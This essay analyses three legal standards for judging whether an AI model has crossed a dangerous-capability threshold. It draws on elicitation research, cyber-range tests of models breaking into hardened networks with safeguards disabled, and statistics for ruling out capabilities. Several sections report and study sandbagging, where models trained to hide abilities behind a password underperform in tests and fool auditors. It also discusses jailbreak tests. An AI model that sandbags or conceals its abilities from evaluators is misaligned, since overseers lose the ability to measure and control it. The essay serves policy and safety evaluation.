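# Demonstrated, reasonably elicitable or merely possible capability as the legal standard for AI thresholds

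## What a capability threshold is and three ways to say a model has crossed it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at a dangerous task that triggers a legal duty or prohibition once an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it. The task might be helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or autonomously breaking into a well-defended computer network. The law might require only another round of tests, or it might ban the model's release. AI companies already use similar thresholds, but they set the resulting duties themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

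Under OpenAI's safety policy, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The word "can" is workable in a company's policy because the company decides what it means. A court would need to know whether it means (1) that somebody has watched the model do this, (2) that a competent team with an ordinary budget could get the model to do it, although nobody has tried, or (3) that an intelligence agency might manage it at enormous expense. Each reading would prohibit a different set of models, and a statute or treaty that doesn't specify one leaves the choice to whoever hears the first dispute.

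### Why a law would name an ability at all

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) sorts thresholds by whether they measure the estimated risk of harm, the model's capabilities, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Compute is by far the easiest to specify. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presents systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. The attraction of compute thresholds, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is that scrutiny can start before risks show up in deployment.

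Compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Better data or a better architecture can raise capability with no increase in compute, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A prohibition based on compute alone would probably catch some harmless large models and miss some harmful smaller ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore uses compute as an initial filter and capability as the trigger for extra safety measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the two as complements and the argument over which is better as misguided. Capability is, however, harder to measure than compute.

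### Why testers have to bring an ability out

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output suits its developers. No one programs the resulting abilities by hand, and no one can yet get a full list of them by inspecting the weights. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why a model acquires a new ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So people find out what a model can do by testing it, and the results depend on how they test it.

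Elicitation is technical work to bring out the most a trained model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists many of the usual methods. Prompting means wording the request well, for instance by asking the model to break a task into parts. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line or internet access. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks. Testers can allow more computing time per task, or have the model make many attempts and keep the best. Fine-tuning, unlike these methods, changes the model's weights by training it a little more on a small set of examples. Much of this is cheap. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*,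 reviewed such techniques and found that most raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

Computing time alone can make a large difference to what a model achieves in a test. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on a task. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports tests in which researchers raised that cap. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly twenty hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. Raising one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with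 no change to its weights, increased the length of cyber task it could complete 80% of the time from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. More tokens do not always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompting never reveals. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do well at coding, mathematics and other tasks only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it, though a multiple-choice exam required a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered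 less, no matter how many the researchers used, which is a problem when no human is skilled enough to write a good one.

A tester who had only prompted those models would have judged them weak. Under-elicitation occurs when a test understates what a model can do because the testers did not try hard enough or in the right way. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test, whether or not its developer intends it.

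### Elicitation cost and the three standards

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt. Their definition deliberately leaves out what fine-tuning could reveal. A legal test needs a measure that covers every method and comes in degrees, and the resources needed to elicit a capability provide one. For a task T, a model M and a date t, let the elicitation cost C(T, M, t) be the least money, time, skill and computing power anyone would need to get M to do T, using the methods known at t. Three standards can be based on this measure.

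- **Demonstrated:** by date t, a recorded test or event has shown M doing T.
- **Reasonably elicitable:** C(T, M, t) is within the means of the reference actor, the hypothetical person or team whose skill, money, time and access the law takes as its measure.
- **Merely possible:** C(T, M, t) is finite. Somebody could get M to do T, by some means, at some price.

Some people inside the companies have independently arrived at something close to the middle standard. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write that a model's absolute ceiling is increasingly hard to establish, and that developers are turning instead to what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. The answer then depends heavily on which actor is chosen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot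 do* (2024) concludes that evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can but might not match a nation-state.

T has to include a success rate. The AI Security Institute recorded that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That result would meet a threshold requiring one success, but not one requiring success half the time. An attacker who can try again will consider the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and failures do no damage, that cost is c/p, or a little over three attempts' worth at 3 in 10. As p approaches zero, the cost grows very large but remains finite, so if any nonzero chance of success were enough, a program printing random characters would count as able to write anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids this by reserving the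 word capability for tasks that a model solves reliably within a finite compute budget, as opposed to lucky guesses. A statute can do the same by including a minimum success rate in T.

The ability must also come from M itself. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single French words into English. The prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply the ability being tested. With fine-tuning, it is much harder to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) is an attempt to define the distinction mathematically.

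Finally, C combines several resources, and some of them cannot be bought. Goemans and colleagues point to gains that depend on restricted assets such as classified data or government-held expertise. If a method costs $1,000 but also needs a secret database of software flaws, an actor without the database cannot use it. The test is whether the reference actor has all the money, time, skill, computing power and access that at least one workable method requires.

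A recorded success puts an upper limit on C. In December 2026 the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on attacks by OpenAI's models against a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). So the computing part of C was at most about $50 for that task. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start. An outsider's costs would also include getting around the safeguards.

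Failing a test does not show that a model lacks a capability. It shows only that one method at one budget did not elicit it, which is why *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a provider's own evaluation as a lower bound on what others may get out of the model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural tests give no upper bound on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

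### One model under three standards

Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that can break into a hardened company network, unaided, in at least half of its attempts. The reference actor is a team of five skilled engineers with $500,000 and three months. A developer releases a model, Heron, in March, after testers have spent $20,000 trying to get it to do this without a success. At that time, the cheapest way to get Heron to do the task would cost $2 million. In June, a hobbyist publishes a better scaffold that lowers the cost to $60,000. Nobody tries the scaffold on Heron until September, when a university team does and Heron succeeds in most attempts.

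| Date | Elicitation cost | Demonstrated | Reasonably elicitable | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2 million | no | no | yes |
| June | $60,000 | no | yes | yes |
| September | $60,000 | yes | yes | yes |

Heron's weights are the same in every row. Most disputes will be about the situation in the June row, because by then an ordinary team could elicit the capability but no one has yet demonstrated it.

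Every capability that meets the demonstrated or the reasonably elicitable standard also meets the merely possible standard, but neither of the first two implies the other. For example, if a national laboratory had spent the $2 million in March and recorded a success, Heron would have had the capability under the demonstrated standard but not under the reasonably elicitable one.

### Capability, knowledge and consequence

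Once Heron's case reaches a lawyer, three disputes tend to get confused with one another: classification (whether the model had the capability on the relevant date), knowledge (whether the developer knew, or should have known, that it did), and consequence (what must now happen to the model and the company).

The word "reasonable" causes much of the confusion here because it means different things in the first two disputes. "Reasonably elicitable" refers to the means of a hypothetical outsider, while "reasonable care" refers to the developer's conduct. Under the middle standard, Heron has the capability in June, even though a developer that tested thoroughly in March may have done nothing wrong. Such cases are plausible. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. If the developer's own engineers had sketched the same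 scaffold in February and told no one, the classification would be the same, but the answer to whether the developer knew about the capability would probably change.

Duties about conduct need not depend on how a model is classified. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* accepts that a provider cannot bound what others will elicit, but would still require it to publish test results as a lower bound, disclose how hard the testers tried, keep monitoring wherever it still controls access, and test before release where it will have no control afterwards. Whether a developer has met these duties does not depend on whether its model turns out to be harmless or like Heron.

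The consequences of crossing a threshold can also vary, and might include a recall, a fine, a notice to the regulator or a demand for stronger safeguards. A drafter who thinks a recall is too harsh for an innocent developer can soften the remedy without narrowing the definition of the capability. OpenAI separates the capability from the response to it in its own practice. When its Astra model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing in the summer of 2026, the company delayed the release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It then strengthened the safeguards. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger safeguards made Astra harder for the public to misuse, while the institute's later runs, with safeguards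 off, showed how much ability the model still had.

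## Counting only what testing has shown

Under the demonstrated standard, Heron's developer would have faced no legal risk until September, when the university team recorded its success. The standard's main attraction is this predictability. People should be able to work out in advance what a prohibition forbids, especially if breaking it can lead to a fine or a recall. Under this standard, a developer only has to check whether anyone has recorded the model doing the task. Under the middle standard, the developer would have had to guess in June what a hobbyist's scaffold would enable Heron to do.

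A recorded test also gives a court something to examine. The court can ask which version of the model the testers used, what tools and instructions they gave it, how many attempts they made and what they counted as success. It can order someone to repeat the test. It doesn't have to speculate about what a hypothetical team of engineers would have achieved. If a later tester fails with a worse scaffold, that doesn't invalidate the earlier success.

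These advantages exist only when a model has passed a test. An untested model and a model that has failed 3,000 tests have the same legal status under this standard, and either could be dangerous.

### What a run of failures proves

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that current testing readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it can't. They use a statistical test to assess the claim that a capability is absent. The regulator picks a success rate p₀ that it will not tolerate, and the tester runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The claim is supported if k or fewer successes would be very unlikely at a true success rate of p₀ or higher.

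The simplest case is k = 0. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that fails 100 times out of 100 could therefore still have a success rate of about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no success.

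Trials of long tasks are expensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful attack on Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardened test network, cost $168. The last column below uses that price, but failed runs might well cost more because they can continue until the budget runs out.

| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no success | Cost at $168 a run |
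|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $840 |
| 10% | 29 | about $4,900 |
| 1% | 299 | about $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about $503,000 |

The relevant row depends on the harm. The law in the Heron example requires success in half of all attempts, so five straight failures would be enough. But an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt who can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts are easy to repeat and failures go unnoticed, the law should use one of the lower rows.

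Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that sequential testing, in which the tester checks results as they come in and stops once they are conclusive, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The counts in the table are already the minimum for each bound, so the saving applies to larger tests that allow for an occasional success. Testing for several capabilities requires more trials for each one. With ten capabilities, a standard correction divides the 5% error allowance by ten, and ruling out a 0.1% success rate then takes about 5,300 failures per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

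The larger problem is that the bound holds only for the elicitation tried, and more trials would not fix this. The success rate p is for a model with a particular prompt, scaffold and token budget. No model finished The Last Ones, the institute's earlier test network, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who saw 3,000 runs fail at 10 million tokens could have correctly reported a success rate below 0.1% at that budget, but would have learned nothing about how the model would perform with a larger one.

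If a model succeeds in all 12 of 12 attempts, its success rate is above 78% with 95% confidence, and if it fails all 12, the rate is below 22%. Better elicitation can only raise the best rate anyone can get from a model, so the lower bound will hold however much methods improve, but a single improvement could invalidate the upper bound.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

Testers can under-elicit a model's capabilities without any bad intent. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as partly a craft whose methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. A single setting, such as the token limit, can decide the result. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. All 12 runs succeeded, but a cap of 50 million tokens would have cut at least half of them short.

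Even a test with a generous token cap can leave the limits of a model's capability unknown. In April 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, found that performance was still rising at that limit, and expected it to keep rising with more tokens. The model got stuck partway through one of the two test networks. The Decoder reported that a newer version later completed both. Because the model had changed, that success can't settle whether the earlier testing had under-elicited the first version. A court would face the same sort of question.

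Sandbagging is harder to handle because the test result is misleading even when the testers are competent. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic measured how well experts could spot it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and hid some of the abilities of two of them behind a password, as Greenblatt and colleagues had done. A model counted as sandbagging if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

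In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models of sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model benign.

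The blue team did much better at recovering the hidden performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it produced false accusations. These errors matter less when a court is deciding whether a model has a prohibited capability, because the court needs to know the model's best performance and can leave open whether the model had been hiding it. They matter more when the dispute is about the developer's knowledge or honesty.

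This result is only partly reassuring. Fine-tuning on other tasks, where the models were not sandbagging, did not work, so testers need a correct example of the prohibited task itself. There may be no such example for an attack that no one has yet carried out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. Their sandbaggers all came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. However, the red team deliberately trained the models to sandbag, which may have made the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. I would put more weight on the blue team's failures than on the success of fine-tuning, since a regulator has to plan for a developer who is trying to fool it.

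### The incentive not to look

Suppose a test costs the developer c and has a probability q of recording the prohibited capability, and the developer would lose L if it did. The expected cost of testing is c + qL. A developer that doesn't test has no legal cost unless somebody else finds the capability. More thorough tests raise both c and q, so the prohibition makes good tests more expensive to the developer than bad ones.

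Developers have other reasons to test, including their reputations, their customers and their own safety policies. In August 2026 OpenAI took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, without waiting for a demonstration. But a law that relies on the demonstrated standard gives a less careful competitor a reason to avoid demonstrating dangerous capabilities. It can do this while still testing, by setting a low token cap, using last year's scaffold or stopping after ten attempts, and it can defend each choice as a matter of budget.

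Mandatory independent testing is a good way to take the choice away from the developer, but it requires considerable time and resources. Constantin reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy network, and then tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it over four days in November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the network to hold out for much longer. An independent tester therefore has to keep building harder tests before the models that need them arrive. It also needs better access than the public gets. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, suggest giving evaluators fine-tuning access and models without safety training, while ordinary users have only a monitored service.

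A second reply is to set a legal minimum of effort. The institute's elicitation checklist suggests what it might include: establish a baseline, run a pilot, find and fix glaring failures, provide suitable tools, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report both positive and negative results. A statute could add a number of trials, a token budget and a round of fine-tuning. Countable requirements are easy to enforce but soon out of date. Requirements such as "suitable tools" stay current longer but leave room for argument, and a developer can meet them all without much wanting to find anything.

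Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead make the developer defend its negative results. They argue that inferring safety from failed tests assumes that the testers considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the test task must also fail the dangerous one, and that the elicitation was adequate. A developer would have to publish and justify these assumptions, where publication is safe, and outside experts would review them. If the justification fell short, development would stop. A developer that had not looked for dangerous capabilities could not justify a claim of safety, so it would no longer benefit from not looking.

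This is the best answer to the incentive problem, but it gives up most of the demonstrated standard, because a model could be stopped without anyone having seen it do the prohibited task. Reviewers would also need to know what "adequate" means. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers might be able to show that they had elicited as much capability as malicious users could. For harm a model might do on its own, testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that testers have done so. Disputes about the quality of the testing would therefore bring back the speculation that the demonstrated standard was meant to avoid.

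### What the Zero Energy result demonstrates

A recorded success should be the easy case, and Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, provides about as strong a record as a court could hope for. The institute (AISI) built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login for any of its domains. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and their instructions gave no guidance on how to do it.

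AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

The Heron law bans models that can break into a hardened company network. GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly over the law's success-rate threshold, since it succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and the law requires only half. For GPT-6 Astra, a court should ask why some runs did not finish. Runs that stopped because the testers' equipment failed can fairly be left out, but runs in which the model ran out of time or budget should count as failures.

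If the statute says only "model", the next dispute would be over what the word means, with each side choosing the meaning that suits it. The institute cautions that, because the safeguards were off, the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Testing without safeguards was right if the law regulates the weights, because safeguards can hide an ability without removing it. But if the law regulates the product as customers receive it, none of the runs demonstrated the prohibited capability.

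The term "hardened" is no easier to apply. Zorz lists ways the network was weaker than a well-run real one. It had no security staff and no human or AI response to an intrusion, although a median run would have given defenders at least 15 hours to notice something. One set of Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. The lack of neglected systems may instead have made the network harder to attack, since they often give attackers an easy way in. The institute also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve these results.

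The setup error is the most awkward fact for a regulator. A misconfigured router let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The developer would say that the testers had supplied part of the break-in, and that nobody has shown the model doing the whole task. The regulator could answer that real networks have misconfigured routers too, and that noticing and using one is part of the skill the law is meant to cover. I find the regulator's answer persuasive as a judgement about danger, but weaker as a reading of a standard that counts only what a test has shown, because it requires inferring what the model would have done with the router set up correctly. The cleanest remedy is to fix the router and rerun the test.

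A court might also consider an earlier, less alarming result. In September 2026 Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. On that evidence alone, GPT-6 Astra would have been legal under the Heron law in September. By 1 December the Zero Energy runs gave a regulator grounds to prohibit it. Both results could be accurate, because the targets differed and the effort put into elicitation may have differed too. To determine whether the model had the capability all along, someone would have to run it against Irregular's targets with AISI's methods and budget.

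## Counting anything a model could be made to do

A standard of merely possible capability would settle the dispute over GPT-6 Astra without another test. If AISI and Irregular tested the same weights, the December success shows that someone could also have got the model to do the task in September, with enough effort.

### The case for precaution

Some harms are permanent. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and nobody can reverse an epidemic that a model helped to start. A regulator who can't correct a mistake later has good reason to act on what a model might do, before anyone has seen the model do it.

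Testers can also miss an elicitation method, which explains the late discoveries that *The Elicitation Game* mentions. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that larger models often gain more from new techniques than smaller ones. If so, today's tests understate the capabilities of the newest models most.

The standard also removes developers' incentive to test poorly or not at all, because failing to find a capability doesn't show that a model is below the threshold. A model's classification also stays the same when a hobbyist publishes a better scaffold.

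An early draft of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) came fairly close to adopting the merely possible standard. It asked developers to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, and only the word "reasonably" kept it short of that standard.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a milder precaution, a safety buffer, under which protective measures start before a model reaches the dangerous level of ability. A statute could do this by lowering the success rate it requires. But someone has to choose the width of the buffer, and a determined advocate of precaution will reply that nobody knows how wide it needs to be.

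### How the standard turns into a test of size

The trouble with the merely possible standard is that it covers far more than its supporters want. The argument has four steps.

1. Elicitation has to include fine-tuning, or the law would miss abilities like those of the password-locked models.
2. The standard sets no limit on the amount of fine-tuning. Ten examples count, and so do ten trillion words.
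3. With enough further training, the starting point stops mattering. An engineer can overwrite every weight in the model, which amounts to training a new model in the shell of the old one.
4. So if anyone could train a model of that size to do the task, every model of that size already has the capability. What its developer taught it, or carefully left out, makes no difference.

In symbols, let F(T, N, t) be the least cost of training a model with N weights to do task T from scratch, using the methods known at date t. For any model M of that size,

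C(T, M, t) ≤ F(T, N, t)

because one way to get M to do the task is to ignore everything it has learned. Whenever F is finite, C is finite too. The test has become one of size, or of training compute, since developers generally spend more compute on larger models.

Leaving fine-tuning out of the definition wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that, with unlimited computing power and access to the fine-tuning data, a base model can approximate the fine-tuned model's abilities through prompting alone. The prompt would contain the whole fine-tuning dataset, as in the French-English dictionary example but on a much larger scale. A minimum success rate wouldn't help either, because a retrained model can succeed every time.

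The natural objection is that a model with overwritten weights is no longer the same model. That seems right, but a law that relies on this distinction must define how much change makes a new model.

### Three models and three retraining budgets

Suppose that training a model from scratch to do a prohibited task takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Three existing models, Kestrel, Plover and Gannet, each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and are large enough to learn the task. Kestrel's training covered nearly everything the task requires, and another 5 × 10²² FLOP of training would enable it to do the task. Plover is a good general model with little knowledge of the field, and it needs another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Gannet learned only to forecast the weather, which doesn't help with the task, so it needs the full 10²⁶ FLOP.

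The law says that a model has the capability if retraining within a set budget would produce it.

| Model | Further training needed | Budget of 0.1% (10²³ FLOP) | Budget of 10% (10²⁵ FLOP) | Budget of 100% (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 5 × 10²² | covered | covered | covered |
| Plover | 5 × 10²⁴ | not covered | covered | covered |
| Gannet | 10²⁶ | not covered | not covered | covered |

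At 0.1%, the law covers only the model that is close to being dangerous. At 10%, it also covers a model that would need a serious training project to become dangerous. At 100%, it covers even a weather-forecasting model, or a network of the same size with random weights, and excludes only models too small to hold the ability.

The merely possible standard sets no limit on retraining, so it covers at least everything in the last column. Capping the computing used for retraining would fix this, but the standard would then cover what an actor with that much computing could achieve, which would make it the same as the reasonably elicitable standard.

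A fixed ceiling in FLOP also loosens over time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. If the compute needed for the prohibited task fell tenfold a year, training from scratch would take 10²⁵ FLOP after one year. A budget that began as 10% of the compute needed would then equal all of it, and Gannet would be covered although nobody had changed it. This would take a little over three years at twofold a year, and about seven months at fiftyfold. A drafter can avoid the problem by setting the budget as a share of the compute currently needed, but then somebody has to keep estimating that amount.

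### Bringing an ability out or putting it in

A statute could instead try to define elicitation so that it excludes teaching. The most promising approach is to measure how much information a model needs before it can do the task. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a single example was enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

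The measure behind this result is excess description length (EDL), which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* defines. The researcher records the model's error on each training example just before the model learns from it, adds up those errors, and subtracts the error that the finished model would make on the same number of new examples:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

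Here ℓᵢ is the error on example i, in bits, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. Suppose two models start with an error of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.5 after five examples, so it has absorbed about 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so it has absorbed about 1,000 × 0.75 = 750 bits. Their scores before and after are identical, but the first model almost certainly had the ability already.

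A court wouldn't need to calculate EDL. A cap on the number of examples is a cruder version of the same idea, and there is some evidence that it can separate models that have an ability from models that don't. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on just 29 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights recovered much of the reasoning performance in question, while the versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse.

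Another option is to cap the number of weights that training may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of the total in a model with billions.

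Any such number will be somewhat arbitrary. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found that 151 kilobytes of added material could adapt a model to perform strongly on some tasks, but they saw no principled way to say how much is too much to count as superficial. Models that had completed only their initial training could need megabytes or gigabytes of material to reach their best performance, and later training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

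A small set of examples can also take a great deal of work to produce. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the size of the finished material but not the effort of finding it. A hundred examples might come from a year of laboratory research or from a much stronger model, and in either case they might give the model an ability it didn't already have. A statute that caps the number of examples should therefore also account for the work of producing them and whether the reference actor could have obtained them.

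*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines training as elicitation if it makes more frequent what a model could already produce within a given budget for sampling and search, and as creation if it brings new behaviour within reach of that budget. The distinction is sensible, but the same training could count as either depending on the budget, so a legal standard would still need to specify a reference actor.

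Scaffolds raise the same difficulty without any change to the weights. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) compared scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini had built for itself with scaffolds that stronger models had built for it. Its own helped somewhat, but the stronger models' helped far more, especially those with the structure of the task built into them. At some point the performance comes from the scaffold rather than the model, yet under a rule that restricts only fine-tuning, all of it would count as the model's capability.

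### Measuring what the model saves

A different approach is to measure what share of the resources needed to produce the ability the existing model saves. Counting only computing, that share is 1 − C/F. Kestrel saves 99.95% of the computing needed to train from scratch, Plover saves 95% and Gannet saves nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly define a model's information about a task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, minus the length of the shortest that does it with the model. Neither length is computable, so researchers can only find upper limits on them.

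The saved share fits the purpose of a prohibition well, because a release is dangerous to the extent that it makes a harmful ability cheaper. It solves the Gannet problem completely, but it doesn't show who could afford the remainder. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, Plover's remaining 5% costs $5 million, which is ten times the whole budget of the reference actor in the Heron law. Kestrel's costs $50,000. A 90% threshold based on the saved share alone would ban both.

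F is also hard to establish, since nobody will spend $100 million training a dangerous model from scratch to settle a lawsuit. F falls as methods improve, so a model's saved share can shrink while its own remaining cost stays the same. The saved share is therefore better used as a second condition, to exclude models that contribute nothing, than as the whole test.

### Two cut-offs for fine-tuned models

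Lawmakers and regulators have already had to decide when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one. A later text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, used fixed compute and cost thresholds. A model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train was a "covered model". Fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. Fine-tuning that didn't meet both conditions produced a "derivative", and the original developer's duty of care extended to it.

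The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a relative threshold for modified models. Someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute.

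Both lines are used to decide who is responsible for a modified model, and both are much too high to serve as the limit of elicitation. In every case that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) charts, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute. It usually did little for general ability, but it could greatly improve performance on narrow tasks, and the dangerous tasks in a prohibition are often narrow.

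One case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed shows how much a model can be taught while staying below the compute thresholds. Google researchers fine-tuned a language model on 118 gigabytes of scientific and mathematical text, using about 10% of its original training compute. On the hardest mathematics tests, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat an unmodified one with 540 billion. Most people would call that teaching, yet it took well under a third of the original compute.

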